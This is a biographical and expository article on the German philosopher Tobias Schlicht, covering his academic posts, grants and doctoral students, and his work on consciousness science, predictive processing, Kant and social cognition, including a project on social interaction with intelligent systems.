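# Tobias Schlicht: academic career and work on consciousness, social cognition and artificial minds

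## Education, academic posts, research groups and students

Tobias Schlicht is a German philosopher of mind who has held a professorship in the philosophy of consciousness and cognition at Ruhr University Bochum since March 2014. Schlicht's university staff profile lists four research areas, which do not include artificial intelligence: consciousness, situated cognition (thinking as something an agent does with its body and surroundings), social cognition (how people understand the minds and actions of others) and Immanuel Kant's theoretical philosophy.

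Schlicht's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a 2022 podcast interview on consciousness, cognition and AI, and a 2023 interview on consciousness and AI for a television series. A philosopher of mind is a sensible person to ask about AI, because whether a computer could have experiences depends on what experience is and what in a brain gives rise to it. Similarly, we need to know what it takes to understand another mind before we can say whether somebody who confides in a chatbot is understanding one or only imagining one. Schlicht had published on mind and brain since 2002 and on social understanding since 2009. His work directly on AI came later, with a project on social interaction with intelligent systems (Interact!, from 2021) and a commentary on AI consciousness in 2026.

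### From Cologne to Bochum

Schlicht studied philosophy at the University of Cologne, along with German literature and modern history, and spent 1997/98 at University College London on a European exchange scholarship. Schlicht completed a master's degree in 2001, and by then was working at the chair of the Cologne philosopher K. Düsing, first as a student assistant and then, until 2005, as a research assistant.

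Schlicht's doctorate dates from 2005. The German National Library catalogues *Erkenntnistheoretischer Dualismus*, a 318-page book published by Mentis in 2007, as a Cologne dissertation of 2005. Schlicht's own CV of October 2024 and an older one, Ruhr University Bochum's *CV*, also give 2005. The CV on the institute's website, Ruhr University Bochum's *Curriculum Vitae*, gives 2007, the year the book came out. German universities generally require doctoral candidates to publish their theses, which is probably how the later date got into that CV.

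In April 2006 Schlicht joined a project on self-consciousness and concept formation in humans, which Albert Newen led at the universities of Bochum and Tübingen. Newen has been his most regular collaborator since, as co-applicant, co-organiser and co-author. In May 2009 Schlicht began leading a junior research group in neurophilosophy (philosophy that works closely with findings about the brain) at Tübingen's Centre for Integrative Neuroscience. He returned to Bochum as a junior professor in September 2010.

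German professors are paid on a scale from W1 to W3. W1 is the junior professorship, a fixed-term post for researchers who finished a doctorate fairly recently. W2 and W3 are for full professors, who usually hold their posts for life. A junior professor has no automatic claim to promotion unless the post has a tenure track. In that case, a successful probationary period leads directly to a lifetime professorship, as the University of Giessen explains in *Tenure-track professorship*.

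Schlicht moved from W1 to W2 through the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. Its Lichtenberg scheme paid for professorships in new and interdisciplinary fields for five to eight years. Researchers chose their own university, which agreed to appoint them if an evaluation went well. The foundation compares this arrangement to tenure track in *Lichtenberg Professorships (completed)*. Bochum had two of these chairs, Schlicht's and one in art criticism, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Lichtenberg Professorships*. The foundation closed the scheme in June 2018, but Schlicht has kept the post and the title. Schlicht was also head of department from 2014 to 2016, then vice dean and dean of studies until 2022.

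### The doctoral book and the explanatory gap

The title of the thesis means "epistemological dualism", and its subtitle names the problem it addresses, the explanatory gap in theories of mind and brain. This gap is the apparent failure of any physical account of the brain to explain why its processes come with subjective experience. Philosophers call such experience phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it is like for a being to see, feel or think something. For example, a neuroscientist might trace every signal that a sip of coffee sends from the tongue to the cortex, and describe how the brain recognises the taste, compares it with yesterday's and finds a word for it. None of this seems to explain why there is something it is like to taste coffee. The survey *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) borrows a phrase from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks why all this processing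 does not happen "in the dark".

Physicalists, who dominate the debate, hold that the mind reduces to the brain and can be explained physically. Some dualists conclude from the gap that consciousness must be distinct from anything physical. Schlicht accepts neither view. In *Erkenntnistheoretischer Dualismus*, a journal article with the same main title as the book, Schlicht (2007) attributes a third position to Kant, who on this reading held it without spelling it out.

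Schlicht first argues that the gap is permanent. He draws on the Transcendental Deduction, the chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that contains Kant's theory of subjectivity. On a common reading of that chapter, knowing any object requires a thinking subject, so a science of objects always presupposes the subject and never finds it among those objects. Schlicht takes Kant's theory to explain why empirical research cannot close the gap, contrary to what physicalists promise.

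In the chapter on the Paralogisms, Kant criticises Descartes for concluding that the soul is a separate substance. Schlicht applies the criticism to modern dualists. That people cannot explain experience in physical terms is a fact about human knowledge, and it does not show what experience is made of. The dualism gets its name because it concerns what people can know and explain, and it leaves open how many kinds of thing there are.

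A critic could deny that there is a gap to explain. David Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, argues that people only feel there is one, because they cannot stop thinking about mind and brain in a dualist way. If Papineau is right, Kant, as Schlicht reads him, has explained why an illusion is permanent. Neither Papineau nor Schlicht treats the gap as evidence for a second kind of stuff, and both would expect the mystery to persist however much neuroscientists find out. They differ over why there appears to be a gap. Schlicht's Kant traces it to the structure of human knowledge and Papineau to a stubborn intuition, and it is hard to see what experiment would decide between them. Papineau spoke at a Tübingen workshop on materialism and consciousness in July 2010, a few weeks before Schlicht submitted his own paper. Schlicht lists the workshop among the events he organised.

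### Dennett against Searle

Before the thesis, Schlicht wrote a German book chapter, dated 2002, on mind and brain in the controversy between the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle. In April 2002 Schlicht also presented a poster, "Problems of John Searle's Biological Naturalism", at a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, and earned a nomination for the best student paper.

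Dennett was a functionalist, meaning he held that a state counts as mental because of its causal role, not the material that plays the role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injuries typically cause and that makes a creature wince, complain and avoid the hot stove next time. If a silicon chip had a state with exactly that role, it would be in pain. Searle instead defended biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on biological features of living organisms, much as digestion depends on a stomach. He thought that a computer simulating a brain would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating digestion does not digest anything.

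Functionalism is broader than the claim that the mind is a computer program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion to people treating the two as the same. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant causal roles are computational, so carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. A functionalist could deny this, for instance by holding that the roles involve a body or a metabolism. The computational view matters most for AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a leading proposal for assessing AI systems takes this view as its working premise and looks for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. The paper adds that the opposing biological views still go back to Searle.

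Each side faces an unresolved problem. In 1978 Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, asked readers to imagine a robot whose head contains a crowd of tiny agents, each doing the job of a neuron. All the causal roles are filled, yet many people find it incredible that the robot as a whole feels anything. Searle's side has to explain which biological features matter and why nothing else could play the same role.

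The title of the 2002 poster suggests that Schlicht saw problems in Searle's position. This does not necessarily mean that Schlicht sided with Dennett. The thesis describes a gap that no empirical account can close, and a functionalist is unlikely to have written that. In 2004 Schlicht presented "Physicalism, Dualism, and a Kantian Alternative" at the same conference series and won the prize for best poster. Dennett later came to Bochum as a guest in 2014, and Searle in 2016. Schlicht also translated a new foreword and an additional essay for a 2015 German edition of *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will.

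### Groups and grants

The first Bochum group, on intentionality, embodiment and self-consciousness, ran from 2010 to 2014. A mental state has intentionality if it is directed at something, as a belief is about its object. Embodiment is the mind's dependence on the body. Schlicht and Newen applied jointly for the group's funding, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the university provided 538,000 euros. During much of the same period, Schlicht also belonged to a Volkswagen-funded project on how people understand each other in face-to-face interaction.

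The Lichtenberg chair came with a larger project, Situated Cognition. Perceiving the World and Understanding Other Minds. The project challenged what Schlicht, in Ruhr University Bochum's *Forschung*, calls the traditional view of cognition, which holds that cognition consists of formal operations on abstract symbols inside the brain. On the situated view, an embodied agent does the thinking, which can extend into the agent's body and the physical and social environment. For example, a person who works out a sum on paper may be thinking partly with the paper. Schlicht puts the grant for 2014 to 2019 at 1,136,000 euros, but the Volkswagen Foundation's database entry, *Situated Cognition. Perceiving the World and Understanding Other Minds*, gives 1,534,000 euros. The foundation's figure may include part of the money for the project's extension, for which Schlicht separately lists 786,600 euros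 from the foundation and the university for 2019 to 2022.

Bochum and the University of Osnabrück then built a doctoral programme around the same idea. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of research in Germany, approved it in December 2016 for up to nine years. Its applicants wanted to replace the view that cognition is a separate stage between perception and action, which Ruhr University Bochum's *New Graduate School "Situated Cognition"* (2016) calls the sandwich model. Newen and Achim Stephan of Osnabrück are the programme's speakers. Schlicht is one of twelve principal investigators and helped to write the application for the second phase. His share of the funding was 260,000 euros up to 2020 and is 335,500 euros for 2021 to 2026.

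Two more grants funded research less focused on the brain. From 2018 to 2021, Schlicht was speaker of a German, Swiss and Austrian project on how people come to understand actions and the reasons for them, with Newen, the Zurich philosopher Hans-Johann Glock and Josef Perner of Salzburg. The project received about 1.2 million euros, of which 324,000 went to Schlicht. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Volkswagen Foundation paid 120,000 euros for "Why do people believe weird things?", a project on conspiracy theories and intellectual vices.

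Some visiting fellows held views very different from Schlicht's. François Kammerer, who was in Bochum on a Humboldt fellowship from 2020 to 2022, defends illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Kammerer's book *House of Mirrors* appeared in 2026. If illusionism is true, the explanatory gap discussed in Schlicht's doctoral thesis concerns something that does not exist. Schlicht and Kammerer organised a workshop on this dispute in September 2022, and Dennett was among the speakers. Another Humboldt fellow, Matthew Sims, works on cognition in organisms without neurons and has written a short book on slime mould.

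### The Rudolf Carnap Lectures

With Newen, Schlicht also organises the Rudolf Carnap Lectures, in which a guest gives three or four lectures as part of a workshop for graduate students. Block and the psychologist Susan Carey lectured in 2012, Chalmers in 2013, Dennett in 2014, Patricia Churchland in 2016, Frank Jackson in 2017, Thomas Metzinger in 2018, and Frances Egan and Robert Matthews in 2019. Cecilia Heyes's 2020 lectures were postponed because of Covid-19. The series resumed in 2023 with Kim Sterelny, followed by Lisa Feldman Barrett and then Peter Carruthers. The group announced in Ruhr University Bochum's *Neues* that L. A. Paul of Yale would give the lectures in May 2026.

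Students in Bochum therefore heard the main positions on consciousness from the people who had developed them. Chalmers thinks that experience is a further fact beyond everything physical, Dennett denied this, and Churchland expects neuroscience to dissolve the question.

### Doctoral students

By October 2024 Schlicht had been first supervisor to ten doctoral students. Ruhr University Bochum's staff page, *Team*, is more recent than the CV and shows where most of them have gone since. Several wrote on either enactivism or predictive processing. Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity of a whole organism in its surroundings, and enactivists usually explain it without mental representations (inner states that stand for something, correctly or incorrectly). Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself.

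| Student | Subject of the thesis | Finished | Second supervisor | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago Arango-Muñoz | Metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of knowing a name one cannot recall | 2014 | Jérôme Dokic | University of Antioquia, Colombia |
| Anne-Sophie Brüggen | Imagination and its content | 2014 | Kathleen Stock | Consulting firm |
| Mark-Oliver Casper | Enactivism and higher-level cognition | 2017 or 2018 | Shaun Gallagher | University of Kassel |
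| Judith Martens | Joint action and control | 2018 | Jan Bransen | Vienna, then University of Antwerp |
| Alfredo Vernazzani | Whether experience and brain activity share a structure | 2018 | Marcin Miłkowski | Bochum |
| Krzysztof Dolega | Predictive processing and consciousness | 2018 or 2019 | Daniel Dennett | Brussels, then Bochum |
| Elmarie Venter | Perceiving oneself and others, in predictive processing | 2020 | Robert Rupert | Edinburgh, then Bochum |
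| Bartosz Radomski | How organisms adapt, according to enactivism and the free-energy principle | 2023 or 2024 | Mark Sprevak | Bochum |
| Yizhi Li | Mind wandering | In progress | Not settled in 2024 | |
| Caroline Stankozi | Coupling | In progress in 2024 | Not settled in 2024 | |

Where the table has two years, Schlicht's CV has the earlier one and the university's pages the later.

A few things have changed since the CV was written. Dolega, with whom Schlicht has written several papers, returned from Brussels in October 2025 as an *Akademischer Rat*, a research and teaching post below the rank of professor. Radomski has stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow. Venter, also back in the group after Edinburgh, is on leave in 2026. Li is still working on the thesis, and Stankozi is no longer listed as a team member. At Kassel, Casper has won three years of DFG funding for a project on the philosophy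 of situated cognition, according to the University of Kassel's *Alle News*.

None of the ten chose artificial intelligence as a subject, but it became part of the group's work in other ways. Tobias Starzak, who joined in 2018 as a specialist in animal minds, went on to manage Interact!. One of Schlicht's master's students wrote a 2021 thesis called "Why substrates should matter less", and a bachelor's student wrote in 2024 on social cognition with AI systems. Liberty Severs, a visiting doctoral researcher from Lisbon, compares natural and artificial agents. In June 2025 the group held a two-day workshop with Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics on *The Edge of Sentience*, his book about beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt. The programme included bumblebees and lab-grown brain tissue, and Birch's closing lecture was on the search for artificial consciousness.

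## Writings on consciousness, representation and Kant

Schlicht argued in his thesis that no empirical account would ever close the explanatory gap. Neuroscientists could still try to find out which brain activity goes with which experience, but in 2018 he argued that even this more modest task is harder than it seems.

### Reports and the neural correlate of consciousness

The neural correlate of consciousness is the minimal brain activity that is sufficient for a particular conscious percept, such as seeing a face. One standard way to look for it uses binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. People see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two, although the light reaching their eyes stays the same. Brain activity that changes along with the experience is therefore a candidate for the correlate. For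 faces, the best-known candidate is the fusiform face area, a region of the temporal lobe that becomes more active whenever people see the face.

The experimenter still has to find out which picture the person is seeing at a given moment. In *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically* (2018), Schlicht argues that both ways of finding this out can lead researchers to identify the wrong brain activity.

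Asking people what they experience is the obvious way to study consciousness, but to report an experience, they have to attend to it and hold it in memory. This takes brain activity of its own, which a brain scan can't separate from the activity underlying the experience. People may also leave things out of their reports. Schlicht describes a patient with brain damage who denied seeing a face on the left when a competing picture appeared on the right. The face area of his brain was almost as active as when he did report a face. Ned Block thinks that such a patient may have experienced the face without knowing it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who equates consciousness with access to information, would count the face as unconscious. Asking the patient again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because he would deny seeing the face in either case.

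Researchers can instead do without reports. Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed people a green grating moving left and a red one moving right, one to each eye. The eyes reflexively follow whichever grating the person currently sees, so the team could infer this from eye movements and pupil size. When people made no reports, most of the frontal brain activity disappeared. This is a problem for Dehaene's theory, which includes frontal activity in the correlate. But the reflexes are unconscious, and Schlicht points out that the brain activity accompanying them may be too. Doing without reports therefore reduces the risk of including too much cognition in the correlate, but adds the risk of including unconscious processing.

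Combining the two methods and keeping only the activity that appears with both would remove the activity due to reporting. But unconscious processing that accompanies the percept would presumably occur in both conditions, so it would remain after the comparison.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed defining consciousness as recurrent processing, in which later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. Researchers could then trust a brain scan over what a person says about their experience. Schlicht considers this premature. There are many rival candidates, and researchers who settle on one by definition may stop investigating the others. Nobody knows why recurrent signals should come with experience, so the new definition might describe something other than consciousness.

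Alva Noë, an enactivist, objects to the whole search because he thinks consciousness is something a whole animal achieves in its surroundings, not something that happens in the brain. Schlicht replies that someone would still have to work out what the brain contributes. These experiments are a reasonable way to do so because they hold the body and the surroundings constant.

Schlicht concludes that researchers will keep finding different correlates of consciousness until they agree on how it relates to attention, access and report. He does not conclude that a science of consciousness is impossible, and he thinks philosophers can help researchers reach that agreement. Phillips (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* and recommended humility. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness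 Science*, still gives limited access to consciousness as a reason why it may be hard to choose between theories. Human reports are at least a sensible starting point, but no one can assume the same of a chatbot's reports.

### Intentionality without representation

Schlicht's other 2018 paper is about intentionality and mental representation. A thirsty hiker's desire is directed at water, even if there is none for miles. The hiker may also wrongly represent a stream as lying behind the next hill.

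Philosophers have usually treated intentionality and mental representation as the same thing, so that a mental state is about water because it represents water. They have then struggled to explain how anything physical, such as a pattern of firing neurons, could be about anything. In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) adopts the enactivist view that this difficulty comes partly from equating the two. He proposes that intentionality belongs to whole embodied agents, typically organisms, which can be directed at objects in various ways, while representation belongs to mental states and their underlying mechanisms. For example, a hiker can be directed at water, while something in the hiker's brain may represent where it is.

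The title mentions radical enactivism because its defenders, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, also separate the two, and argue further that basic forms of cognition involve no representations at all. Among other enactivists, Noë stresses the role of action in perception, and Evan Thompson argues that life and mind share the same basic organisation. Schlicht's proposal allows someone to accept the separation without giving up representations, so it does not imply the radical view.

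Schlicht also objects that enactivism makes cognition as widespread as life. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) argue that if single-celled organisms have cognitive capacities, as many enactivists accept, then enactivists need to explain what a brain adds in the animals that have one. Enactivists also need to explain what the neural processing behind perception is for, if it does not produce representations.

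A defender of the traditional view could object that Schlicht's proposal leaves the original problem unsolved. If the hiker's brain represents the water, perhaps the hiker's directedness consists only in that, and we still don't know how a brain state comes to represent anything. The proposal looks more useful for simple organisms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to be directed at the sugar, whether or not anything inside it represents sugar. But the proposal's defenders then have to explain why a thermostat is not directed at 20 degrees in the same way. Enactivists answer that the bacterium has to maintain itself and the thermostat does not. The main open question is whether that is enough for intentionality, or only for being alive.

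Steiner, in *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, warns that the dispute between radical enactivists and classical representationalists distracts from other views of representation. Frances Egan defends one of those views in *What are Mental Representations?*, a volume that Schlicht edited with Joulia Smortchkova and Krzysztof Dolega for Oxford University Press in 2020. On her deflationary account, when scientists say what a brain state represents, they are adding a helpful interpretation to a computation. Schlicht and Dolega later wrote a German article on mental representations in cognitive science, which PhilPeople's *Institute of Philosophy I & II* dates to 2025.

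Two planned books had apparently not appeared by December 2025. Ruhr University Bochum's *Full List of Publications* still listed as "in preparation" *The Future of the Extended Mind*, which Schlicht is editing with Robert Rupert and K. Harris for Oxford. It did not include *Bewusstseinsforschung* ("consciousness research").

### What predictive processing can explain

Many researchers hoped that a general theory of the brain would guide the search for neural correlates, and predictive processing was the favourite. A post on Andy Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty* illustrates the theory with a coffee cup on a desk. On this theory, the brain guesses what is there, rather than building up the cup from the light that reaches the eye. It then predicts the signals that a cup would cause and compares them with the signals that arrive. If they differ, the brain can revise its guess, or the person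 can move to get different signals, for instance by leaning over to check for a handle. This happens at many levels at once, from edges and patches of colour up to whole objects. The guess that leaves the least error is what the person sees.

Hohwy and Seth (2020) proposed this framework as a systematic basis for finding neural correlates. They did not present it as a theory of consciousness, though they hoped it might become one. Schlicht and Dolega (2021), in *You can't always get what you want*, share some of their optimism but doubt that the framework can serve as either as it stands.

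They first argue that predictive processing does not specify which cells do what. In the best-known model, the brain subtracts its prediction from the input, which requires feedback connections that inhibit their targets, but only about 10 to 20 per cent of the relevant connections end on inhibitory cells. A rival model by M. W. Spratling divides instead of subtracting. It fits the wiring better and assigns the roles to different groups of cells, but it also counts as predictive processing. The philosopher Rosa Cao goes further and argues that researchers could relabel "error" signals as ordinary input without changing what they expect to observe.

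Schlicht and Dolega illustrate this with a brain-imaging study of twenty people by Kok and de Lange. The participants looked at Pac-Man shapes, some of which lined up so that people saw a triangle that wasn't there. Activity in the primary visual cortex rose where the illusory triangle lay and fell where the actual shapes were. This seems to support predictive processing, because the brain seems to fill in the triangle and then treat the shapes as explained, but the researchers could not tell whether the reduced activity reflected a prediction, a violated prediction or both. Anyone searching for the correlate of seeing the triangle would need to know which of these it reflected.

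Schlicht and Dolega's second argument is that predictive processing cannot help anyone choose between theories of consciousness. It is compatible with all the leading ones, including Dehaene's and Lamme's, even though they contradict one another. Supporters cite this compatibility in its favor, but Schlicht and Dolega consider it a weakness. When supporters do explain consciousness, they rely on ideas from elsewhere. Clark, for example, explains why people judge that their experiences have special qualities, and leaves no further experience to be explained. According to Schlicht and Dolega, most of that explanation comes from illusionism. Even a complete list of neural correlates would not explain why any brain activity comes with experience.

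They also argue that one version of the theory makes a false prediction. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who covers the arrowheads can see that the lines are equal, and should then be very sure of it. If people experience whatever their brain is most certain of, as Clark and his co-authors suggest, the lines should still look equal when the arrowheads are uncovered, but one looks longer again.

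A defender could say that covering the arrowheads changes the stimulus, so the brain is making a different estimate. Schlicht and Dolega reply that it is estimating the length of the same two lines both times. A better defence is that Clark's claim concerns the middle levels of the hierarchy, which could still assign high confidence to the lines being different while a higher level represents them as equal. But higher levels are supposed to constrain lower ones, and nobody has said exactly where the middle levels begin and end. The illusion shows that certainty alone can't determine what people experience, though it doesn't refute predictive processing.

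Schlicht and Dolega call their paper "a voice of caution" and say that it is too early to judge the framework. Schlicht also edited a special issue on the topic with two of the framework's supporters. Miller, Clark and Schlicht (2022) introduce the issue in *Predictive Processing and Consciousness*. In his contribution, *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy accepts that the kind of prediction he attributes to all self-organising systems is not sufficient for consciousness, and he looks for specific forms of it that might be. He thereby concedes that the general framework needs something more, although he hopes to find it within predictive processing.

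### Kant and the predicting brain

Swanson (2016) traced some of the ideas behind predictive processing to Kant in *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*. Laiho and Arstila (2026) compare the theory's hierarchy of predictions with Kant's layered account of the mind in *More than roots*.

Schlicht and Newen (2015) had already looked for links of this kind in *Kant and Cognitive Science Revisited*. They examine the claim that Kant is the godfather of cognitive science and accept only some of the proposed connections. They doubt that Kant was a functionalist, for instance, because functionalists usually add that physical mechanisms fill the causal roles. They are more sympathetic to the idea that Kant allowed for perception without concepts, as when somebody finds a thing beautiful without knowing what it is. To make these comparisons, they set aside Kant's central doctrine,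 transcendental idealism, which they thought probably had no bearing on today's science of the mind. Schlicht wrote about Kant again in a 2022 chapter on deep learning, and then took up that doctrine in "Predictive Processing's Flirt with Transcendental Idealism", which the journal *Noûs* published online in 2025 and in its 2026 volume.

Transcendental idealism rests on a distinction between appearances and things in themselves. We experience a coffee cup as being somewhere in space, lasting through time and causing the air above it to warm. Kant thought that space, time and causation are conditions the human mind places on anything it can experience. The cup as we know it under those conditions is an appearance. The thing in itself is whatever there is apart from them, and we can't know what that is like. Interpreters disagree about whether appearances and things in themselves are two sets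 of objects or one set considered in two ways. Cuffaro (2019), in *Kantian and Neo-Kantian First Principles for Physical and Metaphysical Cognition*, reads the doctrine as primarily about the conditions of our knowledge, and Schlicht's 2007 book treats Kant's dualism in much the same way.

The brain in predictive processing seems to be in a similar position. It receives signals and infers what caused them, but can never compare its guess with the cause itself. If what we experience is the brain's best guess, then the cup we experience is part of the brain's model, and we never directly experience the cup in the outside world.

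*A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025), a reply in the journal *Synthese*, summarises Schlicht's argument that predictive processing is committed to transcendental idealism, and that this undermines its ambitions to be complete, realist and naturalistic. Roughly, its supporters want to explain the whole mind, describe a world that exists independently of us, and use only natural science to do it. Idealism could get in the way because neuroscientists know about brains by looking at them, and if everything we see belongs to a model, so do the brains that supposedly produce the model. Thompson raises a similar worry in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, which is that if reality is a hallucination, as a popular slogan for the theory has it, then the theory is part of the hallucination too.

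The reply in *A metaphysics for predictive processing* draws on Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who adapted Kant's ideas to the study of perception. It defends structural realism, the view that we can know how things in the world are related even if we don't know what they are like in themselves. A metro map, for example, looks nothing like the tunnels, but passengers can use it to reach their stop because it shows the stations in the right order. Similarly, a brain could correctly represent the structure of the world, including the structure of brains, without direct access to it.

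Structural realism answers the worry about circularity, since a theory produced by a model can still be correct about structure. It is also close to Kant's view in many respects, because what things are like in themselves remains unknown. Structural realists and Kantians still disagree about whether successful prediction justifies believing that the structure exists independently of us. A structural realist says it does, since otherwise the success would be a coincidence. A Kantian can answer that predictions succeed only within experience, so they would succeed just as well if the structure came from us.

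## Social cognition, from human encounters to chatbots and robots

Schlicht's second line of work concerns social cognition. People cannot experience each other's mental states, but they usually know roughly what others feel, think and intend. They need this knowledge to coordinate even simple plans, such as meeting for lunch. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how people acquire it.

### Theory, simulation or interaction

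One account of social cognition is that people understand each other by using a theory. In *Mittendrin statt nur dabei* (2013), a German book chapter on how social cognition works, Schlicht explains that the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors mean this literally. On their view, beliefs and desires are unobservable, like quarks in physics, but assuming that they exist helps to explain and predict what people do. Children revise this theory as they grow up.

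Defenders of this view, known as theory-theory, cite the false-belief test. A child watches a character, Sally, put an object in one place and leave the room. A second character, Anne, then moves it. Most three-year-olds expect Sally to look where the object is now. Most four- and five-year-olds expect her to look where she left it, because they understand that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

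The philosopher Alvin Goldman and other simulation theorists find this needlessly complicated. They think people can use their own minds as a model. To predict what a friend will do after missing a train, someone can pretend to have missed it, see what they would decide, and expect the same of the friend.

Shaun Gallagher rejects both accounts in his interaction theory. He holds that people interacting with each other can usually perceive feelings and intentions directly in faces, gestures and movements, and seldom have to infer or simulate them.

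### Goldman and the person model theory

Newen and Schlicht criticised Goldman's theory in a 2009 paper, which appeared in a volume of essays on Goldman with his replies, according to Philosophie.ch's *Tobias Schlicht*. Schlicht's 2013 chapter briefly gives two objections and refers readers to the earlier paper for a fuller criticism.

The more serious objection is that before pretending to be the friend at the station, a person has to know which beliefs and desires to pretend to have. The friend might be rushing to a job interview, or might be secretly glad of an excuse to stay at home. Simulation cannot supply this information because it depends on having it already. A simulation theorist could reply that people start from their own beliefs and correct them when a prediction fails. That would fit the three-year-olds' mistake rather well, but making the right correction still takes some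 knowledge of how the other person differs. Goldman's own version of the theory includes elements of the theory-theory, which Schlicht considers a major concession.

The other objection is that simulation theory does not match experience. People who see someone in pain typically feel pity, not pretend pain. Simulation theorists such as Goldman can answer that the simulation is unconscious, but theory-theorists say the same about the inferences they posit, so introspection cannot decide between the two theories.

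Newen and Schlicht's alternative, the person model theory, starts from what people already know about each other. A person model is a bundle of information about an individual or a type of person, such as bus drivers. It can be an implicit person schema, which includes things like a face, a voice and a way of moving, or an explicit person image, which includes what one could say about the person, such as their job or opinions. Somebody might use the schema to recognise from a friend's footsteps that the friend is in a bad mood, and the image to work out that a missed interview is the reason.

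In *A Multiplicity View for Social Cognition*, a later reply to a critic, Newen distinguishes how people find out about others' mental states from how they store what they find out. Person models mainly explain the storage. This makes the theory easier to accept but less of a rival to Goldman's, because a simulation theorist can agree that people store knowledge in person models and still insist that they apply it by simulating.

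### Taking part and looking on

Schlicht belonged to "Being addressed as You", a project on face-to-face understanding that the Volkswagen Foundation funded with 320,000 euros from 2010 to 2013. He lists the psychiatrist Leonhard Schilbach, the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy and the neuroscientist Chris Frith among the partners. They studied the second-person perspective, that of someone interacting with another person rather than just watching.

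Neuroscientists had by then found two brain networks that seemed to support the two older theories. Mirror neurons, first found in macaques, fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another monkey do so, which simulation theorists took as a sign of simulation. A different network becomes more active when people think explicitly about what others believe, which seemed to support theory-theory. Schlicht points out that the experimenters had built the theories' assumptions into their experiments, in which participants typically watched other people without being able to respond to them. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained about this kind of research in 1980, remarking that "nobody stops to give grades" when people are really engaged with one another.

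Schilbach, Schlicht and five others took up this complaint in "Toward a second-person neuroscience" (2013). The abstract on PhilArchive compares the brain processes behind social encounters to dark matter, because researchers had barely begun to study them. The paper's premise is that social cognition differs fundamentally between interacting with others and only observing them, so neuroscientists should study encounters as they happen.

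For example, in an experiment by Schilbach's group, people in a brain scanner exchanged glances with a face on a screen that they believed another participant controlled. When they got the face to follow their gaze to an object, activity rose in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward. When they followed its gaze instead, activity rose in part of the prefrontal cortex. This difference shows that it matters who leads, but it does not by itself show that taking part differs from watching. A computer controlled the face, so the participants' belief that they had a human partner was enough to produce these responses.

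The journal printed the paper with commentaries. Søren Overgaard and Joel Krueger objected that it wrongly attributed a spectator's view to those who think we perceive other minds directly. Gallagher, for example, already gives interaction a central role. *The second person in the theory of mind debate* raises the separate problem that Reddy and Gallagher use "understanding" in a different sense from the older theorists. A baby who laughs when her father pretends to drop her may understand him in Reddy's sense without attributing any belief to him. If so, the second-person approach is not a third answer to the older theorists' question.

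In 2013, Schlicht argued that social cognition is basically know-how. Babies learn how to deal with their caregivers long before they could have a theory about them. Other strategies develop later and build on this skill, and even adults resort to theoretical reflection only in exceptional cases. He thought that the older theorists had gone wrong partly by looking for a single method, and that Gallagher's theory had problems too.

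The cases do not seem so exceptional. People often wonder why somebody has not answered an email, with no face or gesture to help them. Other Bochum philosophers have since defended a larger role for inference. According to Ruhr University Bochum, Julia Wolf, Sabrina Coninx and Newen argued in 2021 that people use several strategies but that mindreading (inferring mental states from behaviour) remains important.

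In "Individualism vs. Interactionism about social cognition" (2017), written with Judith Martens, Schlicht returned to the role of interaction. Individualists explain social understanding by what goes on in each person, while interactionists think that the interaction itself can be part of the explanation. For example, two people in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, although each wants to let the other pass. An individualist would explain this by two people reacting to each other, while an interactionist would say that the pattern becomes partly independent of them and shapes what both of them do. The two sides disagree about whether interaction only helps people to understand each other or is part of that understanding.

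Three years later Schlicht questioned an attempt to unite the rival theories through the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework closely related to predictive processing. In *Explaining or redefining mindreading?* (2020), Dolega, Schlicht and Dennett doubted that a common formalism would reveal how mindreading works, since it might only describe mindreading in new words. Schlicht and Dolega raised much the same objection about predictive processing and consciousness a year later.

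Schlicht's English book on the whole debate, *Philosophy of Social Cognition*, came out in 2023, after a shorter German introduction in 2018. Ruhr University Bochum announced a Chinese translation in 2025.

### Interact!

By then Schlicht was also working on human encounters with machines. Interact!, a Bochum project on new forms of social interaction with intelligent systems, ran from November 2021 to October 2024. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded it with 2,035,892 euros, of which 339,000 went to Schlicht, the project's speaker. His co-applicants were Newen, the educational psychologist Nikol Rummel, the media scholar Anna Tuschling, the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar and Matthias Weiss. Six postdoctoral researchers worked with Schlicht and his co-applicants.

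The *Project Interact!* group at Ruhr University Bochum describes two sets of questions. The first is about how social media change the way people deal with each other, for better (families keeping in touch over long distances) and worse (filter bubbles and conspiracy theories). The second is about which stance people should take towards AI systems and how the two should work together in schools and workplaces. The group warns that simply applying the principles of human interaction to machines risks anthropomorphizing them, or crediting them with human qualities they lack. AI systems can simulate emotions, it says, but people should still distinguish them from sentient human beings. This assumes that the systems are not sentient, which is a separate and disputed question.

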